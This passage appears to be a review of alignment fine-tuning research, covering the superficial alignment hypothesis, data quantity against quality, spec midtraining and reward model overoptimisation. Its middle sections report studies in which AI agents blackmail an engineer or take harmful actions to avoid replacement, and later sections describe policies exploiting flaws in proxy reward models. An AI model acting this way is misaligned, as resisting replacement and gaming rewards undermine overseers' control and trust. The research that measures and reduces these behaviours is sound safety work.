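Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers could give a weaker model ChatGPT's abilities. They fine-tuned models of 1.5B, 7B and 13B parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, much of it from conversations users had shared online. The results initially looked excellent, with crowd workers rating about 70% of the imitation models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

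The models had mostly learned style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untuned LLaMA model also wrote a list 13% of the time. This rose to 50% after 20 million tokens of imitation data and 81% after 150 million, close to the 83% agreement between two ChatGPT answers. The share of outputs with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% after 20 million tokens. But accuracy on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving did not improve, and sometimes fell.

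The effect of fine-tuning on knowledge depended on what the examples covered. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7B model scored 17 before fine-tuning, 10 after training on the broad conversations and 22 after training on 6,000 questions and answers similar to the test. The 13B model scored 20, 15 and 27, and ChatGPT scored 31. The larger model lost two points less from the broad data and gained two points more from the targeted data, but such small differences on one benchmark are weak evidence about the effect of size.

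These results are consistent with both premises of the superficial alignment hypothesis, and Gudibande and colleagues agreed that pretraining is the main source of a model's ability. But they exposed a problem with the evidence for the hypothesis's conclusion, because LIMA's headline results were also preferences of crowd workers, who may miss factual errors in a confident, well-organised answer. The team found that using a larger base model improved both the ratings and the test scores far more than adding imitation data did. However, their smallest model came from an older family than the other two, so better pretraining may explain part of that trend.

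Imitating style can help with alignment when the goal is to teach a model a manner of responding, since copying that manner is most of the task. With more ChatGPT data, the imitation models also wrote less toxic text and declined questionable requests in a similar way to ChatGPT.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, challenged the conclusion that few examples are enough. They fine-tuned base models of 7B to 70B from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on maths, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Instead of asking which answers people preferred, they measured accuracy on benchmarks. It rose as a power of the number of examples:

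accuracy = a × D^(1/b)

For the 8B Llama 3 model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the fitted constants give 36% accuracy at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500. Unlike the laws for loss, this one describes accuracy, which rises with more examples but cannot exceed 100%, so it must eventually break down. Within the range tested, though, there was no sign that 1,000 examples were enough for maths.

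More data helped less with instruction following, which is closer to what most people mean by alignment, than with maths. Ten times the data multiplied the same model's maths score by 1.35. It multiplied the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, by 1.21 when the training prompts contained constraints similar to IFEval's and by 1.12 when they were ordinary questions.

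Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning errors kept falling. This supports the idea that models learn style quickly, and suggests that fine-tuning does more than teach style. The correlations they cite as further support are less convincing, because the total number of maths mistakes correlated almost as strongly with formatting errors (r² = 0.93) as with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98).

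In one comparison, an 8B model trained on the LIMA examples got 14.7% of the GSM8K test right, while another 8B model trained on 1,000 maths problems got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's evaluation prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer 84% of the time and the maths-trained model's less than 1% of the time. Part of the accuracy gap may arise because only the maths-trained model had practised the expected answer format. Even so, the results show that a less accurate model can have a higher win rate.

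These results may not refute the premise that alignment teaches only style. The 8B model could have gained the reasoning ability in pretraining and learned from the extra examples to use it more reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and accuracy alone cannot rule it out.

They tested the premise about knowledge more directly, using 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended. After fine-tuning on the events, the base model answered 65% of direct questions about them correctly, and a model that had first trained on multi-step reasoning answered 81%. On questions that required combining the event with another fact, the scores were 37% and 55%. Some of the reasoning-trained model's lead came from being better at answering questions, since it had scored 32% on the direct questions before it saw any of the events, against 8% for the base model. The results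 show that fine-tuning can add knowledge, but a hundred added facts hardly contradict LIMA's claim that models learn "almost entirely" in pretraining.

Some of the disagreement comes from vague terms. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters of the hypothesis have used different kinds of evidence, including how few examples a model needs, how few weights must change and how much a good prompt can achieve alone. It proposes program length as a common measure, so that a task is simple for a model if a short program can get the model to do it well. In tests on two open models, SmolLM3 and the 7B Olmo 3, post-trained checkpoints needed far shorter programs than checkpoints from before post-training to reach the same strong performance. On this measure, pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy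 to reach. This preserves much of the original idea without implying that 1,000 examples are always enough.

### Whether larger models need fewer demonstrations

The table compares two Llama 3 models of different sizes, using scores calculated from the curves that Raghavendra and colleagues fitted.

| Task | Model | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
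| Maths | 8B | 34.2% | 47.0% | 13 points | 19% |
| Maths | 70B | 53.3% | 68.7% | 15 points | 33% |
| Instruction following | 8B | 46.9% | 55.6% | 9 points | 16% |
| Instruction following | 70B | 55.9% | 67.9% | 12 points | 27% |

The 70B model gained more points and removed a larger share of its errors on both tasks. But its maths score grew by a smaller factor, 1.29 compared with 1.37 for the 8B model. Llama 2 shows the same pattern between 7B and 70B. On instruction following, the 70B model's score grew by a slightly larger factor in both families. In these maths results, the larger models therefore gained more from extra data when measured in points, but less when measured proportionally.

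From the same constants, we can estimate that the 8B model would need about 1,070 examples of instruction following, or about 2,500 of maths, to match the 70B model's score after 100. Each example takes almost nine times as much compute in the larger model, so fine-tuning the 70B model would take about 80% as much compute as fine-tuning the 8B model for instruction following, and 35% as much for maths. Doubling the model's size improved scores about as much as doubling the instruction data or nearly tripling the maths data. Zhang and colleagues measured a much larger equivalent, 5 to 11 times the data, for loss on translation and summarisation. These ratios are rough because there were only a few runs at 70B.

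These scores depend on ability as well as style, so they don't necessarily contradict the implication that models of different sizes need a similar number of examples. Formatting errors alone levelled off after about 100 examples in both the 8B and the 70B model, as expected under the hypothesis.

There is little evidence about small models. Gudibande and colleagues included a 1.5B model, but they were testing large amounts of imitation data. LIMA and the study by Raghavendra and colleagues included no models smaller than 7B. A 1B model might learn the style from 1,000 examples as easily as a large one, or it might need many more to write in that style consistently. The footnote about stability at 7B gives only slight reason to suspect that it would need more.

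### Which datasets work

If quantity predicts success poorly, another property of the data may predict it better. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) carried out 1,070 fine-tuning runs on 12 base models and ten datasets, and evaluated the results on 12 benchmarks. All the base models had roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the study cannot show an effect of model size, but it can show which findings hold across models of similar size from different developers.

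The best predictor of the gains was the training data's perplexity under the base model, with lower perplexity tending to bring larger gains. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and it is low when the model already predicts the text well. The length of the examples correlated only modestly with the gains, and similarity of content between the dataset and the benchmark had almost no correlation with them (r = 0.11, not statistically significant). However, maths data did help with maths, and code data with coding.

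The perplexity result makes sense if fine-tuning mainly selects among things a model can already do, because familiar text would then require the least change. But ten datasets are a small sample, and they also differ in topic, length and authorship, so the correlation doesn't show that rewriting a dataset to lower its perplexity would improve the outcome.

Across most of the base models, two general instruction datasets, Alpaca and UltraChat, usually helped, while FLAN hurt performance on most benchmarks. Benchmarks that improved together in one model usually improved together in others. The relationships between datasets were less stable, and two datasets that complemented each other in one model could conflict in another. A developer can therefore learn something from results on another company's model, but the data mixture used for that model may not work as well on their own.

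Harada and colleagues also compared training on 1,000 and 20,000 examples in three base models, and found no consistent gain in accuracy from the larger set. This seems to conflict with the rising curves of Raghavendra and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that Raghavendra and colleagues tested each model on the task it was trained for, while Harada and colleagues tested every model on a wide range of tasks. More maths examples can keep improving a model's maths without improving much else. The number of passes through the data also differed, with ten in one study and three in the other.

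Harada and colleagues also found that training on 1,000 of LIMA's carefully curated examples brought no substantial gains over training on 1,000 of Alpaca's. LIMA had beaten an Alpaca model in its original test, but that test measured human preference at 65B parameters, whereas ten of Harada and colleagues' twelve benchmarks measure maths, coding or knowledge. LIMA's examples may well be better for chat without being better for these other skills.

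### Quantity against coverage

Developers have a fairly clear idea of what additional examples for a maths benchmark should look like, but they cannot list every situation in which a model might behave badly. Alignment training therefore has to generalise to situations they haven't thought of.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared several kinds of data by fine-tuning the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model on different datasets. They tested each version for agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent in a fictional scenario does something harmful, such as blackmailing an engineer, to reach its goal or avoid being replaced. They measured how often the model took the harmful option, averaged over three tests.

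| Training data | Amount | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

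Training on about 10,000 examples of the right behaviour, in scenarios very similar to the tests, had surprisingly little effect. The team then generated new answers with added instructions about values, and removed those instructions before training. The new answers showed equally good behaviour but explained more of the ethical reasons for it, and training on them reduced harmful actions much further. Nearly tripling the amount of this improved data helped again.

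In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the examples look quite unlike the tests. Training on it still matched the best result with 1/28 of the tokens. The model trained on advice also did best overall on an automated audit that checked for misaligned behaviour more broadly. Training on scenarios like the tests had not reduced misalignment on held-out audits. Such training can therefore make a known test less informative without making the model much safer elsewhere.

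The quality of the advice was essential. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the advice barely worked, and the rate of harmful actions was 19%. Counting examples or tokens would not distinguish this version from the one that worked.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the original problem came from pretraining. They argue that when alignment data doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it has learned about how AIs behave, including from science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. On this account, alignment training selects a character from those the model can already portray, much as LIMA's examples select a style. But ordinary chat examples may not teach the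 model to keep the same character in every setting.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large, carefully made set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Larger document sets generally gave better results, although the smaller sets also differed in content. Most of the experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models, and the team acknowledges having no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

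In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the value of stated reasons with a much simpler behaviour. They trained a 4B Qwen3 model on maths solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training solution also began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5% with the same number of examples.

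In a control experiment, replacing the reason with an irrelevant sentence about the question belonging to a larger set still produced boxes in 62.5% of answers, and other filler sentences produced them in at least 21.5%. The researchers have no explanation for this. The reason clearly helped, but much of the improvement may have come from something other than its meaning. Following a formatting rule that is always stated is also very different from ethical reasoning.

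De la Fuente and Conmy also trained a 4B Qwen3.5 model to show concern for animal welfare or for its own continued operation, using answers rewritten by either GPT-4.1 or the model itself. GPT-4.1's versions produced the stronger trait but caused a larger drop on GPQA, a difficult science test. Text close to a model's own output, which has low perplexity, may therefore preserve more ability but teach less of the new behaviour, so the dataset with the lowest perplexity is not necessarily the best one for alignment.

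### Teaching the principles before the demonstrations

A few demonstrations are usually consistent with many different principles. For example, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 8B Llama 3.1 models on identical statements of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Before this, one model had trained on documents that explained these preferences by the value of affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by attachment to America. After fine-tuning, the first model favoured affordable options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

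Model spec midtraining applies this to safety. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, a written description of how it should behave. Li and colleagues wrote a spec that explains, among other things, why an AI should accept its own replacement. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary single-turn conversations and tested them as email agents that could do harm to avoid being replaced.

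Together, the documents and fine-tuning reduced the average rate of misaligned actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on examples with written-out reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

The team also varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. On Qwen2.5-32B, models that had seen the documents matched those that hadn't with about 40 times fewer examples. On Qwen3-32B, they did so with about 60 times fewer when the examples contained no written-out reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. The largest dataset was 64 times the size of the smallest, so a 60-fold reduction means that nearly the smallest dataset with the documents worked as well as nearly the largest without them.

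These savings don't count the text in the documents. If a fine-tuning example averaged 500 tokens, 80,000 of them would come to 40 million tokens, about as much text as the documents contain. The method would then need fewer demonstrations but not much less training text. On Qwen3-32B, the advantage disappeared with the largest datasets that included reasoning, because both methods came close to zero misaligned actions. The curves come from a single training run at each setting. Both models have 32 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether the saving depends on model size.

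The spec's content mattered even when the amount of training data was the same. Li and colleagues compared a spec of five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misaligned actions. The explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

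OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports less encouraging results from a larger experiment. OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of text about AIs choosing to behave well, eight times as much as Li and colleagues used. The model did better on multiple-choice questions similar to this text, but it showed little consistent benefit on realistic chat tests and none on average when it acted as an agent. On most of the chat tests, a model trained on stories of AIs behaving badly did about as well.

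The amount of text is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies, since the larger dataset had the weaker effect. The documents in OpenAI's experiment described AIs in fictional scenarios, whereas those of Li and colleagues explained the principles the model itself should follow. OpenAI also left out safety training after the documents to isolate their effect. In Li and colleagues' experiments, documents alone and demonstrations alone both fell far short of the combined result, so the lack of demonstrations in OpenAI's experiment may account for much of the difference.

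## Reward models: parameters, comparisons and the limit of optimisation

Reward models let training go beyond imitating demonstrations, but only until overoptimisation begins. How soon that happens depends on how many parameters the reward model has and how many comparisons it was trained on.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The simplest test of a reward model is how often it picks the answer people preferred in comparisons left out of its training. Early estimates differed on whether parameters or data raise this accuracy more. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the parameters added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the comparisons added about 1.1. In *WebGPT* (2021), which studied a model that answers questions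 by browsing the web, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues found that doubling the comparisons added about 1.8 points and doubling the parameters only 0.4, although the trend for parameters was noisy.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers fitted one formula to both quantities, using comparisons of how helpful two answers were:

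accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

In the formula for reward model accuracy, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons adds about twice as much accuracy as doubling the parameters, and slightly more than quadrupling them. The formula did not hold for the summarisation data from 2020, where the learning curves changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

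There is probably no general exchange rate between parameters and comparisons. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compares four preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples, and for most of them extra data did not improve accuracy on most tasks. On RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, extra data sometimes lowered the score. Disagreement between people also limits accuracy. On news articles, OpenAI's 6.7B summarisation reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, and labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, so a larger model could hardly have scored much better.

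Loss can change more regularly with model size than accuracy does. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) proposes a separate pretraining stage for reward models and reports that validation loss in this stage fell as a power law in parameter count (R² = 0.989). However, loss and accuracy are both measured on a fixed set of answers, whereas in RLHF the answers shift towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

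### A large reward model in place of people

The OpenAI summarisation team trained several policies against one reward model, some lightly and some heavily, and asked labellers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the quality predicted by the reward model kept rising while the labellers' ratings fell, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred.

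Measuring such a curve for many reward models would take an enormous number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model, the 6B reward model from InstructGPT. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as the preferred one. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they held out a tenth for testing. They trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

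The set-up also puts every policy's final score on a common scale, which raw rewards from separate reward models lack. The same gold model scores every policy, and Gao and colleagues rescaled its scores so that the starting policy averages zero and the standard deviation is one.

The experiments used two methods to optimise against the proxy. The first was reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in the main experiments. The second was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n doesn't train the policy, but it changes the distribution of answers, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. This is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

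### The rise and fall of true reward

For both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell. Two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold reward and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues fitted the coefficients α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast the reward rises early on, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink as the policy moves further from its starting point. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then checked it at n = 60,000, where it still held. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise in reward.

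The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero, and further optimisation lowers it. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd.

Under both methods, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. In best-of-n, α also varied smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, so the benefit of a larger reward model came entirely from its smaller β.

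A small change in β has a large effect in the second formula because β is in an exponent. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36, where d = 2.7 and the KL divergence is about 7.4 nats. If a larger proxy lowers β to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves to about 20 nats. Reducing β by a fifth therefore lets the policy move almost three times as far in KL before the gold reward starts to decline, and raises the peak reward by about a third.

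Gao and colleagues associate α with random noise in the proxy score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores would partly select for answers whose noise happened to be high. If noise and gold scores varied equally, the gold score would rise only half as much as the proxy score. Under standard assumptions about the noise, though, it would never fall. They attribute the fall in gold reward, and so β, to the policy reaching answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might have learned that longer answers are better because that was true of every answer it trained on. On this interpretation, a larger reward model is mainly more robust to unfamiliar answers.

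The KL divergence at the peak is not comparable between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used far more KL to achieve the same improvement, since it can change the policy in ways that don't affect reward. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold reward. A KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on the training settings.

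### New comparisons and repeated ones

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. Below about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, which is surprising if bigger models learn more from each example. The researchers mention that unpublished results at OpenAI contradicted this finding, so it may be specific to their set-up.

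The threshold might have reflected too few training steps rather than too little data. To test this, they trained some proxies for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons and others for one pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons, which takes the same number of steps. A reward model that performs at chance has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

| Training data | Validation loss | Improvement over guessing |
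|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 |

Repeating the data left the gold reward after optimisation unchanged, while four times as much new data raised it substantially. But the test covers only the range around the threshold, where new data should help most, so it does not show that a second pass through 100,000 comparisons would be useless.

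Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxy reward models with equal validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more comparisons, and found weak evidence for this. If they are right, a developer could choose whichever is cheaper. However, Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for how the coefficients α and β depend on the amount of data.

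New comparisons may help more if researchers collect them during training, on answers from the current policy. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β × d × log k to the final gold reward. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round add up to d.

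### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing formula for data. They argue that the best attainable gain in true reward grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning the furthest the policy may move from its starting point. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Extra optimisation brings nothing if the data cannot support it, and extra data brings nothing if the policy is not allowed to move.

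Their theory reduces alignment to a problem of selection. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. The dataset holds M comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen before anyone knows the rewards. A policy then picks a relevant answer with the help of the dataset, and its expected gain over a starting policy that ignores reward cannot exceed

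σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof has one argument for K and another for M.

The starting policy chooses answers independently of reward, so the reward of its answer is a random draw from the normal distribution, and very high draws are exponentially rare. A new policy can make them more common, but a standard inequality from information theory limits how much a given KL divergence K can raise an average. Applying this inequality to the reward multiplied by any positive number t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which limits the gain to σ√(2K).

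The number of comparisons, M, limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one brings an average gain of zero. The policy can therefore do no better than to pick the best relevant answer in the data, which contain at most 2pM relevant answers on average. Even if the comparisons revealed the exact rewards of these answers, the gain could not exceed the expected maximum of that many normal draws, which grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The gain is therefore at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits apply, so the gain cannot exceed the smaller one.

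The growth is slow because the normal distribution has a thin tail, in which each further step up is much rarer than the last. The table gives the ceiling that M imposes for two values of p.

| Comparisons | Ceiling if p = 1 | Ceiling if p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.45σ | 3.04σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39σ | 4.29σ |
| Increase | 21% | 41% |

With p = 1, a hundred times the data raises the ceiling by about 21%. Doubling the ceiling from its value at 10,000 comparisons would take about 8 × 10^16 comparisons. More data helps more when p is smaller, because fewer of the compared answers are useful for a given prompt, but the ceiling still rises slowly.

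Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get near the ceiling by comparing every pair within a small group of answers instead of spreading the comparisons thinly across many. With 10,000 comparisons, it can rank a group of 141 answers this way, and it then picks the highest-ranked relevant one. When both K and the data are large, the gain comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. The same holds for noisy labels when answers are ranked by the share of comparisons they win.

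### Testing the ceiling

To test the law on language models, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 answers from a fixed 4B policy and formed 300 pairs, for a total of 300,000 comparisons in the full dataset. Smaller datasets used fewer prompts, and the smallest had two prompts and 600 comparisons. They then used each proxy to score 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

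For the 0.6B proxy, √log M fitted these peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The fit was almost as good for the larger proxies, with an R² of 0.989 for 1.7B and 0.972 for 4B. Replacing best-of-n with a reweighting of the answers that imitates ideal KL-penalised training gave nearly the same figures. Using noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, also gave nearly the same figures, with slightly looser fits.

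The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. At 0.6B, plain log M fitted almost as well as √log M (0.990), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Statistical tests favoured √log M only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The choice between the two forms matters little within the range tested, but it would matter when extrapolating to a hundred million comparisons.

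The experiment also mainly tests the part of the law that concerns M. The strongest selection, best of 8,192, has a KL divergence of 8 nats, while the natural logarithm of 300,000 is 12.6. With p = 1, the KL budget would have been the tighter limit for most of the datasets, so extra comparisons should have stopped helping. Since the gold reward kept rising, p would have to be about 0.005 or less for the law to hold literally. That seems plausible, because most answers to one prompt are irrelevant to another, but nobody has measured p.

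The practical advice is to increase the KL budget in step with log(pM), so it depends on the uncertain value of p. A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. For 10,000 comparisons, the rule gives about 9 nats if p = 1, equivalent to picking the best of 27,000 answers, and about 4 nats if p = 0.005, equivalent to picking the best of 136. The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works, because each tenfold increase in data adds 2.3 nats whatever the value of p. It would need recalibrating for reinforcement learning, which uses KL much less efficiently, and Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies.

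Their theory also explains why the gain levels off but not why it falls. It assumes a proxy that gives each answer its expected reward given the data, and with such a proxy a larger budget never does harm. Real reward models give confident scores to answers that their training data gives no basis for scoring, which presumably causes the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. The theory also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but they were not for four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. Finally, it leaves out collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, which might be the best way to get more from each label.

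### More prompts or more answers

The same number of comparisons can come from many prompts with a few answers each or from a few prompts with many answers each. In the experiment just described, every increase in data came from new prompts. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) compared the two options by training reward models on a set of 11,000 maths questions. In one series, they kept all the questions and increased the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and increased the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. Both series include a dataset of about 55,000 solutions, with 5 solutions to each of 11,000 questions in the first and 40 solutions to each of 1,375 questions in the second.

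They judged each reward model by letting it choose among 4 or 64 solutions to new problems from MATH-500, a maths benchmark. Adding questions and adding solutions per question both helped, but for a training set of a given size, more questions always beat more solutions per question. The difference was larger when the reward model chose among 64 solutions, which is a harder test of its judgement. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of questions. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, not which of two answers someone preferred, so the result may not transfer fully to preference data. But it fits the finding that repeated comparisons add very little, since a fortieth solution to the same problem probably resembles some of the first 39.

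### Preference models up to 72 billion parameters

Human labels are too expensive for experiments with tens of millions of comparisons, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used free votes from internet forums in *WorldPM*. They built 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, by pairing answers to the same question that had received different net votes. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B, 7B and 72B parameters on these pairs, using each pair once, and measured the loss on three groups of test sets, 12 in total, all from other sources. Adversarial tests contain answers that read well but include planted errors or miss the question. Objective tests have answers that are verifiably right or wrong. Subjective tests record which answer a person, or GPT-4, liked better.

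| Tests | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Loss falls with more data | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Objective | No improvement on any test | Slight improvement on some, worse on harder ones | Loss falls on all |
| Subjective | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The adversarial result is encouraging for RLHF, because a policy can exploit a reward model that overlooks such flaws. On the objective tests, more data helped only if the model was large enough. This dependence on model size is stronger than a law with separate terms for size and data would predict. However, three sizes are too few to show where between 7B and 72B the change happens.

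On the subjective tests, which are closest to what RLHF usually tries to capture, loss soon stopped falling and sometimes rose. The 72B model was not noticeably better than the 7B. Wang and colleagues think that style is part of the reason. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length. They were right in 82% of pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% of pairs where people had preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy rose steadily on the pairs where the shorter answer was preferred and stayed about the same on the others, so the models were learning to rely less on length. But many subjective tests reward long, heavily formatted answers, so a model scores worse on them when it stops favouring such answers.

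Wang and colleagues adjusted the scores for length and formatting, and the 72B model then beat the 7B on most of the subjective tests. Size therefore does seem to help with subjective judgement once style is controlled for. More training data still brought no improvement. The researchers suspect that forum votes and the test labels also conflict in ways they could not measure. If so, the lack of a trend would reflect a mismatch between the voters and the labellers as much as the limits of scale. Even so, a developer cannot count on matching one group's preferences by collecting more votes from another.

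The source of the data mattered as well as the amount. 7B models trained on 800,000 pairs from a single forum scored 84 on RewardBench with Stack Exchange data, 77 with Reddit data and 69 with Quora data. Training only on pairs from the mathematics section of Stack Exchange gave a score of 83.

Training on forum votes first also helped the model learn from human labels, especially when there were few of them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on three preference datasets, with and without the forum stage. On OffsetBias, one of the adversarial tests, the forum stage raised accuracy from 79% to 87% when the dataset had 7,000 comparisons, but only from 83% to 86% when it had 800,000. At 72B, scores improved most on objective tests and did not improve consistently on safety tests.

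Hou and colleagues found a similar split when they used 9B and 32B reward models to train the same 9B policy. With four answers per prompt, the policy's average score on five benchmarks, most of which test reasoning, rose from 50.7 to 52.3 with the smaller reward model and to 53.5 with the larger. But the smaller reward model gave clearly better results on AlignBench, a test of general preferences in Chinese. They suggest that the larger one may have fitted noise in the preference labels.

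### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

Many recent reward models write out a verdict instead of producing a number. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested such judges on creative writing, at sizes from 0.6B to 14B parameters. They trained these judges on verdicts from a gold model, a 32B judge that was itself trained on votes for stories on Reddit. Some judges learned to name the better story straight away, and others learned to reason in writing first. Each judge then trained policies by comparing pairs of stories as the policy produced them.

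Training with a larger judge generally produced a better policy, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. With judges that answered without reasoning first, a 4B policy reached a highest gold rating of 1,488 when trained with a 4B judge, 1,549 with an 8B judge and 1,719 with a 14B judge. These are Elo ratings, so the 231-point gap between the 4B and 14B results would usually mean winning about 79% of comparisons. Among judges that reasoned first, the 8B did slightly better than the 14B.

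At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on held-out stories more often than the judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the direct judges trained the policy with the higher peak rating. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore not a safe basis for choosing a reward model. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference in policy ratings.

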